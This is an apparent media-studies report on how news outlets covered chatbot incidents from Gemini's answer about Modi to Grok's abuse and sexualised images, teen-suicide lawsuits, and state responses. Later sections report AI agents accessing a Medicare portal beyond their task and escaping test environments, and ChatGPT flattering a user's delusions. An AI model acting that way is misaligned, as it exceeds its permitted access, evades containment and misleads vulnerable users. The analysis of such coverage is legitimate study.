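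Ray objected to the contrast more than to the answer about Modi. He accused Google of training Gemini to treat "American non-allies, American allies and Americans" differently, according to Indian Startup News' *How Gemini AI sparked tensions between Google and the Indian government*.

Three screenshots are weak evidence for that. The technology policy expert Pranesh Prakash pointed out that a language model can give opposite answers to the same question at different times. The reply about Trump also began with a remark about elections, so Google had probably set Gemini to avoid questions about American candidates. That would explain the difference between the replies without any intent to target India, though Indians could fairly ask why Gemini didn't also avoid questions about a politician facing an Indian election that was then a few months away.

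### From a post on X to a threat of prosecution

A journalist at the Indian news site Firstpost shared the screenshots, called Gemini "downright malicious" and urged the government to take note. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, replied on 23 February that the answers broke Rule 3(1)(b) of India's internet rules and several provisions of the criminal code. The Wire, a news site critical of the government, reported that he responded in less than 12 hours.

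Press reports had also prompted the privacy inquiries into Lee Luda and ChatGPT. In the Gemini case, a journalist directly asked the government to act, and other journalists then reported that it was acting.

The minister did not explain how Gemini had broken the rule. As The Wire quotes it, Rule 3(1)(b) requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to stop users from posting certain kinds of material, including patently false statements. Gemini's statement that people had accused Modi of fascist policies was true.

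Google replied on 24 February that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics, according to The Pioneer's *Gemini not always reliable in responding to prompts* (2024). *AI tool's reply on PM Narendra Modi has Google in trouble* reports that Banerjee had already put the question to Gemini on the evening of 23 February and got a different answer. Gemini wrote that some people accuse Modi of being a fascist while others defend his policies. Google may have adjusted the program, or the answer may have differed by chance.

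Some outlets later reported that Google had apologised. Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* (4 March 2024) relied on Chandrasekhar, who had told The Times of India that the company apologised in response to a government notice. Google may well have done so in private, but its public statement, as quoted in Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, contains no apology. The headline therefore presented one side's account as fact.

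### The advisory of 1 March and its withdrawal

A week after the minister's post, his ministry sent technology companies an advisory. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) told them to do the following "with immediate effect":

- obtain the "explicit permission" of the government before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and label the models as fallible
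- make sure that their systems permit no bias or discrimination and do not threaten the integrity of elections
- mark synthetic media that could mislead people, so that officials could trace its origin
- report within 15 days on what they had done

The ministry also reminded companies and users that they could face prosecution for breaking the underlying law.

Google had defended Gemini by saying it was not always reliable, and the ministry now wanted companies to seek permission for unreliable models. Chandrasekhar himself linked the two on 2 March, when he called the Gemini episode "very embarrassing" and said that a company could not escape prosecution by arguing that its platform was still being tested, according to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*.

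Every language model makes mistakes, so under the advisory's wording officials could have treated any of them as unreliable. Bindu Reddy, who runs the American company Abacus.AI, read it that way and wrote that companies would need approval even to deploy a small, freely available model, and that the paperwork would help monopolies. Pratik Desai, whose start-up Kisan AI was training a model to recognise crop pests and diseases, called the advisory "terrible and demotivating" after four years of work. Other founders argued that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. If they were right, the rule would have been harder on Indian firms, which had nothing to do with Gemini's answer, than on Google.

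Chandrasekhar retreated on 4 March, writing on X that only "significant platforms" would need permission and that start-ups were exempt. He did not define the term, as Deccan Herald noted in its headline, *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term*. He also described the permit as an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary replied that the state has no part in a private lawsuit. Another lawyer, Apar Gupta, asked which law allowed the ministry to issue the advisory.

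On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission. The right-leaning magazine Swarajya reported plainly that the government had reversed its decision. The Wire had already written that the minister had to "scramble" to clarify his position. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, written at a research institute in Singapore, Nachiappan (2024) took the same two weeks as proof of the government's agility. That is generous, because the government would not have needed to change course so quickly if it had consulted start-ups beforehand.

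### Foreign bias, free speech and "woke" AI

There is no systematic count of how the press framed the Gemini affair. The six-country study of AI harms has figures for India, but it doesn't count stories about Gemini separately. The comparison below therefore uses selected articles, nearly all in English.

| Frame | Who was harmed? | Who is blamed? | Remedy proposed or taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bias and national dignity | Modi and India | Google and its Western training data | Prosecution, Indian data, a regulator |
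| Free speech | People who criticise the government | The minister | Independent oversight instead of a politician's |
| Start-up costs | Indian developers | The ministry | Withdrawal of the permission rule |
| "Woke" AI, in the United States | Conservatives and historical truth | Google's staff | Google paused its image generator |

Much of the Indian coverage on the first day came from the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI). In NewsDrum's *Netizens allege bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024), PTI reports that Gemini made "uncharitable comments" about Modi but does not quote them, so readers learned that the minister considered the answer illegal but could not judge it for themselves. Udayavani's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024), published on the Kannada-language newspaper's English site, has the same text under a bolder headline.

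Banerjee's article in The Tribune went further than the agency. It stated in the reporter's own voice that Google's AI had produced "biased and illegal" responses before, although no court had ruled on any of them.

Opponents of the government also exaggerated. The Wire opened its report by writing that Gemini "had said yes" when asked whether Modi was a fascist. A year later, Varma (2025) wrote in *The AI Bias Against India* that Gemini had labelled Modi a fascist. Varma's article appeared in Organiser, a weekly close to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew. Gemini had reported other people's accusations, but both publications presented them as the chatbot's own verdict. The stronger version was useful to The Wire as a plain truth about Modi and to Organiser as an insult to him. Both fail the test for sensational reporting, because the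 screenshots were public.

American commentators were arguing about Gemini in the same week for another reason. Its image generator had produced historically false pictures, such as America's founding fathers as people of colour, apparently because Google had tried too hard to make its images diverse. Google apologised for inaccuracies and paused the generation of images of people. In The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024), published on 24 February, the columnist Ross Douthat considered an alarmed reaction and a more relaxed one. In the alarmed view, Google had merely been too blatant about a bias that the whole internet shared in a subtler form. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation* (2024) records that the website ZeroHedge, further to the right, ran the headline "Google AI Says Calling Communism 'Evil' Is 'Harmful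 And Misleading'" on 25 February.

Indian and American critics both accused a liberal elite in California of building its politics into a machine and passing them off as neutral. The Firstpost journalist used the American word, writing that Gemini was "not just woke". The Wire suspected that right-wingers around the world were coordinating their attacks on Gemini, but it offered no evidence, and people who use the same social network can pick up each other's vocabulary without coordinating.

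The critics made different demands because they had different ways to put pressure on Google. American conservatives could embarrass the company, which corrected its product, while an Indian minister could cite a rule and threaten prosecution. American reporters covering India focused on that threat. Nover's *A warning from India*, written for the American outlet GZERO, centred on the minister's accusations, and Coda Story reported the minister's warning alongside a Fox News editor's complaint that Gemini had invented quotations to disparage his book. The invented quotations are arguably the more serious fault, since nobody has shown that Gemini's sentence about Modi was false.

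### Grok's Hindi slang

A year later another American chatbot, Grok, was far ruder to Indians, and many of them enjoyed it. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people on X can question it by tagging it in a post. Its answers are public, so they can cause controversy without anyone sharing a screenshot.

In mid-March 2025 a user asked Grok to list their ten best "mutuals", meaning accounts that follow each other. The user then made some harsh comments, and Grok replied with slang and abuse in Hindi, according to Telangana Today's *Centre seeks reply from X over its chatbot Grok's controversial responses* (2025). Other users rushed to provoke similar replies in Hindi, Telugu and other languages.

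On 16 March, the broadcaster NDTV ran the story under "Offbeat" with the headline "Elon Musk's Grok AI Goes Desi, Unleashes Hindi Slang And Sassy Comebacks On X" (*Grok Hindi*). ("Desi" means local or South Asian.) This cheerful, anthropomorphic reporting suited xAI, which had advertised Grok in 2023 as having "a rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humour not to use it. A company that markets rudeness as personality can present an abusive reply as the product working properly, a defence Microsoft did not have with Tay.

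Varma noted that the insults were misogynistic, which people who found them funny had overlooked. The point appears in a Hindu nationalist weekly as part of a case against foreign AI, though feminists might have been expected to make it first.

#### Grok as a truth-teller

People soon asked Grok about politics. The German broadcaster DW reported that Grok, citing "public perception trends", called Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, more honest than Modi. Journalists who disliked the government presented such answers as plain speaking. The News Minute's *AI vs BJP* called Grok an "unlikely force" against the party's online propaganda. The BBC reported that Grok had become a favourite of Modi's critics, according to Hindi (2025), in *Pal*.

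Grok's origin was probably part of its appeal. Musk had promised an "anti-woke" chatbot, so its criticism of a right-wing government looked more credible because it went against the bot's expected bias. The Wire noted that websites had just removed material critical of a billionaire heir's private animal sanctuary, which Modi had visited. In that climate, editors had another reason to quote Grok, because they could print a harsh judgement of the prime minister and attribute it to a machine.

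The answers don't justify the trust. When a user asked how many press conferences Modi had given as prime minister, Grok replied that he had held only one, in 2019, then mentioned a joint press conference with Trump in February 2025. The two statements are consistent if joint appearances don't count, but Grok did not say so. Which politician is more honest is a matter of opinion, and a chatbot trained on posts and articles will tend to repeat whatever opinion is common in them. The software developer Paul Paras explained Gemini's answer the same way in 2024, saying that the more articles link Modi with fascism, the more a model will connect them.

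Varma drew the opposite political conclusion from this technical point. He argued that if models repeat their data, and the data are mostly Western, they will repeat Western criticism of India. He wanted Indian data repositories, lessons in AI literacy and a body to monitor what AI systems produce about Indian affairs. The premise is reasonable, but his evidence is weaker. He cited a finding that GPT-4 Turbo answered only 46% of questions on global history correctly, but a low score on world history does not show a bias against one country. The monitoring body would not necessarily make answers about India more accurate either, since the minister in 2024 had objected to an answer without disputing its facts.

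Grok had users on more than one political side. iTiger's *Indians have unlocked a Genie in Grok AI* describes people using it to confirm what they already believed, and reports that it gave blunt answers about both Modi and Gandhi. In *X in India*, Waghre (2025) wrote that the replies only seemed to dispute right-wing narratives, which is a more careful claim than the "AI vs BJP" headline.

The replies that made the news were also unusual. *Asking Grok* (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges on X, not only in India, and found that people mainly asked Grok for context or to check a claim. The median reply was displayed 44 times and got no likes, reposts or answers. Journalists and popular accounts gave a few replies an audience that Grok would seldom have reached alone, much as the theory of social amplification predicts.

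#### What the IT ministry did

On 19 March, unnamed sources told PTI that the ministry was "in touch" with X and would examine why Grok had used abusive language, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). The next day, Lokmat Times reported in the headline of *'Mind Your Grok'* (2025) that the government "warns" X. That headline was stronger than the known facts, because an official said the ministry had sent X no formal communication or notice, as Agrawal (2025) reported on 21 March in *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*.

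Inc42's *Centre Seeks Clarification From X On Responses Of Its Chatbot Grok* (2025) used Grok as a source on the inquiry, quoting its statement that the government had asked X about "my replies & training data" and that this "might've caused a brief glitch". Grok had no evident access to what officials had told X. It may have been repeating news reports, which Inc42 would then have been quoting second-hand.

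Agrawal reported that officials were trying to decide whether the user who types the prompt, the maker of the model or the platform is liable for an abusive reply. In 2024, Chandrasekhar had decided in half a day that the company was liable.

It is unclear why the government was so much gentler with Grok. Free Press Journal's *User And Elon Musk's AI Abuser* (2025), an editorial published on 24 March, suggested that Delhi did not want to escalate while it was courting Trump, who was close to Musk and was threatening tariffs on Indian exports. The ministry may also have remembered the start-ups' anger over the 2024 advisory, and no general election was approaching this time. According to The Wire's *Govt in Touch With Elon Musk's X*, X had meanwhile gone to court in the state of Karnataka over the government's use of the law to block online content, and a hearing was due on 27 March. That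 case was about takedown orders, not Grok, but the two stories broke in the same week and readers could easily have confused them.

India's IT ministry sent X a formal order about Grok in January 2026 over sexual images of women, according to LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026).

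## 2024 to 2026: deaths, sexual images and agents that left their test environments

Before late 2024, most chatbot incidents that made international news were about offensive words, with the exception of the 2023 death in Belgium. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. Over the next two years, many of the biggest stories were about people who had died, gone to hospital or found sexual images of themselves online, though stories about offensive words continued. This is an impression from the prominent cases, not a count.

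### Two lawsuits over teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had hired the developer's co-founders.

The New York Times ran a column about the case by Kevin Roose, to whom Bing's chatbot had declared its love the year before. The headline was "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" No court could consider the question in that form because nobody can sue a program, so Garcia's lawyers had to name companies and describe what the companies had done wrong.

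The companies at first argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output, and Google said it had no part in developing the product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case early on free speech grounds, according to Particle News. On 7 January 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that both companies had agreed to settle the case and several similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. JURIST called the settlement a landmark, but it gives other families little to rely on because its terms are undisclosed and there was no ruling on fault.

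Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

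OpenAI first expressed sympathy and published a blog post about planned safeguards. In November it told the court that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the program had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also argued he had "misused" the product. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that advised the parents' lawyers, lists the case as filed and gives no outcome.

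The Center for Humane Technology emphasises that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, while OpenAI emphasises that the chatbot referred him to help 100 times. Both figures come from the same chat log, and both can be correct, because a message urging someone with suicidal thoughts to call a crisis line may count towards each. A reporter who prints only one gives readers a poor idea of the conversations.

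#### Who acted and who is blamed

Reporters covering Tay had blamed users more often than Microsoft, but coverage of the lawsuits focused on companies and named executives. In December 2025 the estate of a woman in Greenwich, Connecticut, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft, and 20 unnamed employees and investors. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first such suit to connect a chatbot with a homicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

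Reporters still described the chatbot as the one that acted. Tech Justice Law Project's press release on the Raine case, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), said in its headline that the family alleged ChatGPT had "coached" the boy. Bloomberg Law used the same verb when summarising the accusation in November, and the Associated Press wrote that a chatbot had allegedly "pushed" Garcia's son. Readers of these stories learn that a machine did something terrible and that a company may have to pay for it.

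The choice of verb also shows how much plaintiffs influence the coverage. Reporters on the Raine case began with an account that the family's lawyers had prepared, much as reporters on Tay had repeated Microsoft's account of a coordinated attack. OpenAI's full reply came three months later. Most of these stories pass the test for avoiding sensational reporting, because they attribute the claims to a lawsuit, but those claims are one side's argument and may be untrue.

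OpenAI's argument about misuse resembles Microsoft's defence of Tay, since both companies pointed to what users had done. Microsoft risked little by saying this because its users were trolls, but a company that says it about a 16-year-old who has died will find it much harder to win public sympathy.

Court filings about suicide are unusually difficult to report. The World Health Organization asks journalists not to describe the method, reproduce final messages or attribute a suicide to a single cause. A lawyer suing for wrongful death may need to do all three, so a reporter who summarises the complaint faithfully can break the guidance. The advice about causes also suits the defence, which wants readers to know about Adam's earlier distress. Newsday's version of the Associated Press story gave the number of the American crisis line, 988, but that does not help a reporter decide what to quote.

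#### California's law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Garcia had campaigned for it. It covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, and companies that run them must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled
- have a published procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services
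- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors

People whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Newsom also signed a less famous law, AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't stop journalists from writing that a chatbot did something by itself.

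### ChatGPT's "self reflection"

In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal sent its subscribers an alert saying that, in "a stunning moment of self reflection", ChatGPT had admitted to fuelling the delusions of Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man in Wisconsin. The next day the media critic Parker Molloy quoted the alert in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an article in Molloy's newsletter The Present Age, and objected that a program that generates text cannot reflect or admit anything.

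The article behind the alert, The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025), is a careful investigation in most respects. The reporter, Julie Jargon, interviewed Irwin and his mother and read the complete chat log from May onwards. Irwin believed he had found a way to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT told him his theory was sound. When he asked whether he was unwell, it answered that he was not, "by any clinical standard". He went to hospital twice in May with manic episodes, the second time for 17 days.

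The supposed confession came after Irwin's mother typed "please self-report what went wrong". Her prompt assumed that something had gone wrong, so it was as leading as Blake Lemoine's question to LaMDA. ChatGPT produced a plausible criticism of the earlier conversation, which it could do without any knowledge of why it had flattered Irwin. The Journal wrote that the bot "fessed up" and listed the bot's "self-report" among the article's sources.

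The alert therefore fails the intention part of the test for sensational reporting, although the danger to Irwin was real and the article itself quoted his mother's prompt.

Molloy argues that such wording protects companies by shifting blame to the machine. She thinks the real story was about OpenAI, which in April, a month before Irwin's worst conversations, had withdrawn an update because it made ChatGPT too flattering. The Journal had also reported the withdrawal, along with a comment from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, that companies were trading off work on reducing flattery against releasing new models.

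Molloy's alternative headline, "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway", goes further than the evidence. OpenAI knew that one version was too agreeable, but that does not prove it knew the version Irwin used could contribute to a manic episode. Brundage had also left the company the year before. Molloy also offers no evidence that readers of anthropomorphic headlines blame companies less. The suspicion is reasonable, but the coverage of one case cannot confirm it.

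The Journal's later work relied more on documents. In August, its reporters analysed a large set of publicly available ChatGPT logs and found similar delusions in many of them. They then broke the story of the Greenwich killing, according to *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, a finalist entry on the Online Journalism Awards site. Irwin sued OpenAI that November, so in his case the reporting came before the lawsuit.

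### Grok praises Hitler, July 2025

In March 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok amused many Indians with abuse in Hindi. In early July, after an update that Musk had promoted as an improvement, it began praising Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and insulted politicians in Turkey and Poland. Reporters covered the incident much as they had covered Tay, which had also repeated extremist language in public nine years earlier.

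Musk blamed users at least in part, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI later apologised and instead blamed a code change that had made Grok echo extremist posts on X for 16 hours.

Many outlets reported the apology as the chatbot's own. An NBC News headline said that Grok "issues apology", which Molloy thought should have read that Musk's company apologised. Connecticut Public's *Grok, X's AI chatbot, is under scrutiny* (2025) was more accurate, as the host said that X had apologised "via Grok". The NBC headline named the wrong author, but the company had made a real apology.

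#### Turkey, Poland and the United States

On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting religious values, the founder of the republic and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Daily Sabah, a pro-government Turkish newspaper, stressed that the case was the country's first official investigation of a chatbot. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) presented the order as another step in a long campaign against critics, and listed websites that had been blocked and journalists who had been prosecuted. In Pakistan, Dawn led with Grok's ridicule of Erdoğan and religious values.

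Some foreign reports exaggerated the order. Value the Markets wrote that the court "ordered a ban on Grok", but the authorities had identified about 50 posts and Grok remained available in Turkey. Global Voices described the order accurately but treated Grok as a victim of censorship, asking it how it was coping with the decision and printing its reply that it was "not sweating it too much".

Polish officials were also angry about insults to politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, but they could turn to the EU instead of blocking anything themselves. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reported that, on the day of the Turkish order, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate. He made the request under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes the largest platforms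 assess and reduce the risks of their services. Quartz's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok is under fire after insulting Polish politicians* quoted him as speaking of "a higher level of hate speech, which is driven by algorithms". An article reposted by the Lemkin Institute quotes him as saying that freedom of speech "belongs to humans". On that view, removing a chatbot's posts restricts no one's freedom of speech, although people who read or prompt the chatbot might disagree.

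American reports focused on antisemitism and Musk. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group, condemned the posts, but the federal government signed a contract with xAI within days. Swindle (2025), in *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, put the contract and the Commission's summons to xAI in the same headline. The American and European actions did differ, but the Pentagon gave similar contracts to three other AI companies at the same time, so xAI's contract was hardly a response to the posts.

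The Commission took no action beyond a meeting that month. It opened a formal investigation of Grok in January 2026, after users had made sexual images of real people.

### The sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026

In late December, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes on 6 January, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026).

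The number of abuse images is harder to establish. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Her source, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Vergnolle presents this estimate as a minimum and counts all the images as abuse material, though not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition. There was no need to lower the standard of evidence, since even a small fraction of that number would be appalling.

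#### An apology nobody had made

In early January, Reuters reported that lapses in safeguards had led to the images, and attributed this explanation to the chatbot with the words "Grok says". *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, published in The Present Age, cites a Newsweek headline saying that Grok "Apologizes" and a CNBC report that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. User Mag found similar wording at local NBC and CBS stations and several national outlets.

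Grok wrote the apology because a user had asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note". When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off. xAI itself sent journalists an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". In July, headlines had attributed a company statement to the chatbot. This time they reported an apology and repairs, though the company had promised neither and Grok was still producing the images days later. Reuters changed its headline and added reporting, according to Techdirt, while most of the other headlines remained online.

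Most of the outlets that critics named were American, though User Mag's list included The Guardian. The German site netzpolitik took a different approach in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026), which put the story under "digital violence" and connected the images with a wider trend of abuse against women. That framing focuses on the people in the photographs and does not depend on the chatbot's output about itself.

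#### Eleven responses

The table compares both Grok episodes. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and South Korea, the third column relies on the official statements that reporters quoted, so it shows the official framing better than the range of local opinion.

| Episode | Place | What coverage stressed | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Turkey | Insults to Erdoğan and religion, or censorship | A court blocked about 50 posts, and prosecutors investigated |
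| July 2025 | Poland | Hate speech and insults to politicians | Asked the European Commission to investigate |
| July 2025 | United States | Antisemitism and Musk's control of Grok | The Pentagon signed a contract with xAI |
| January 2026 | India | Women's dignity and obscenity | Ordered X to remove images, audit Grok and report within 72 hours |
| January 2026 | Indonesia | Human rights and dignity | Blocked Grok on 10 January and restored it conditionally in February |
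| January 2026 | Malaysia | X's reliance on users to report abuse | Blocked Grok on 11 January and restored it later that month |
| January 2026 | Japan | X's failure to prevent the images | Asked X for improvements and raised the possibility of legal measures |
| January 2026 | South Korea | Protection of minors | Asked X for a plan to protect young users |
| January 2026 | Britain | Illegal images and child safety | The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January |
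| January 2026 | European Union | Violence against women, and the platform's duties | The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January |
| January 2026 | United States | The supposed apology, Musk, and gaps in the law | California's attorney general opened an investigation |

Officials in Asia and Europe agreed to an unusual degree in January that X was responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) carried X's statement that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but governments addressed their demands to the company. Indians had disagreed about whether Gemini's answer on Modi was an insult or a fair summary, whereas hardly anyone defended digitally undressing children. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X, but that argument was hard to use in defence of the images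 themselves.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok before any European regulator had opened a formal investigation, even though studies of ordinary AI news find a friendlier tone in much of Asia. Japan and South Korea made requests instead of blocking it, so the responses do not divide simply between Asia and the West. Officials' legal powers probably explain more than attitudes to AI do. Indonesia and Malaysia already had systems for blocking websites with sexual content, while Ofcom must publish a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can make a final one.

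The same announcement could also lead to very different news stories. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) described risks from illegal content, including manipulated sexual images. The two-paragraph report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *EU investigates Grok, X's recommender systems* (2026), mentioned only risk management and recommendation algorithms. Nothing in it was false, but readers would not have learned from it that anyone had been hurt. CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) had much the same emphasis as Xinhua's report.

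Some outlets relied on other outlets' reporting. Indonesia Tribune used material from DW and the BBC in its report on the British investigation, although Indonesia had its own dispute with Grok.

#### After the headlines

X restricted image editing to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced broader limits the following week. The official cases have moved more slowly. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, leaving X as its target, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. The investigation was still open then.

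The European case was also unresolved in early December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cited internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The January stories about Grok's apology had mostly left out such decisions inside the company.

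An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not finished enforcing the old one. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) give a reason to go beyond the DSA: most such images are on small, often offshore sites, while the law's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. They add that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove the images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no deadline.

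The researchers' main finding is that one in six women in the European Parliament, 46 in total, is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They found manipulated images still online for eight of these women. Many of the others appeared on pages that linked their names or portraits to an AI tool, or in old search results. A headline saying that one in six had been shown in deepfake pornography would therefore be wrong, although a page inviting strangers to make such an image is also harmful.

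### Agents that broke into other systems

AI companies had meanwhile begun to sell agents, programs that use a language model and tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it in September, when the government announced that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

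The first headlines differed on who was responsible. Coker's headline named the agent as the hacker. In Australia, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) attributed the hack to OpenAI and warned that three other government systems might have been compromised. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) focused on the months OpenAI took to tell anyone. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and raised the incident in a speech at the United Nations.

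"Hack of Medicare" is accurate, but it would make many Australians think of their own medical claims. The target was a statistics portal, which is much less alarming. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. A reporter could support both judgements, because a small breach can still show that a company has lost control of its software.

Later, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to investigate who had known what and when, and found delays and worries in Canberra too. The government now appeared possibly at fault as well as a victim. American and British readers had much less reason to care about that, so it was a natural question for a local publication to pursue.

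#### What is new

Earlier chatbots caused offence or harm through what people read on a screen or what companies did with users' data, but an agent can open files on somebody else's computer. That changes which words count as anthropomorphic. "Sydney wants to be alive" attributed a wish to a program on the basis of its text, while "the agent accessed non-public files" describes an event that computer logs can confirm. "Rogue" and "escaped" are harder to justify because they suggest rebellion, when the agent may only have pursued its task past a boundary. Fortune nevertheless used "rogue" in an October 2026 headline about 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published.

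Developers are also now a main source of incident reports. Users had screenshots of Tay and Grok, and Irwin's mother had the chat log, but with an agent, the company often holds the only complete record, and outsiders can't reproduce the event by typing the same prompt. Journalists must then decide how far to trust a statement from the company they may end up blaming. A company that publishes its failures can also look more dangerous than one that keeps them private.

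In 2017 newspapers falsely reported that Facebook had shut down bots that were escaping its control. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Reports of machines out of control now have much better evidence behind them, although that evidence doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape.

Other familiar frames have returned with it. Albanese complained about a foreign company, much as the Indian minister did in 2024, though Albanese was objecting to an intrusion rather than an opinion. Journalists mostly no longer blame a malicious user, because no user goaded the agent into opening the portal. They blame the developer, the machine and the officials who should have been watching.

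European coverage has again turned to legal questions. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the Commission might have no power to punish a company whose agent left its test environment.

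## What surveys record about trust, country by country

The large international polls measure attitudes to AI in general, not to Grok, Lee Luda or any other chatbot that made the news. They can show whether Americans worry more about AI than South Koreans do, and a few can show whether worry rose after a series of negative stories. Across the polls, separate questions cover worry, trust in AI and trust in governments to regulate it.

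### Worry, trust in AI and trust in the state

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. Pew interviewed national samples totalling 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and ran two surveys in the United States in March and June. It did not poll China. It interviewed people by telephone in Japan, South Korea and Europe, and face to face in India. To measure worry, Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asked how much people trusted their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

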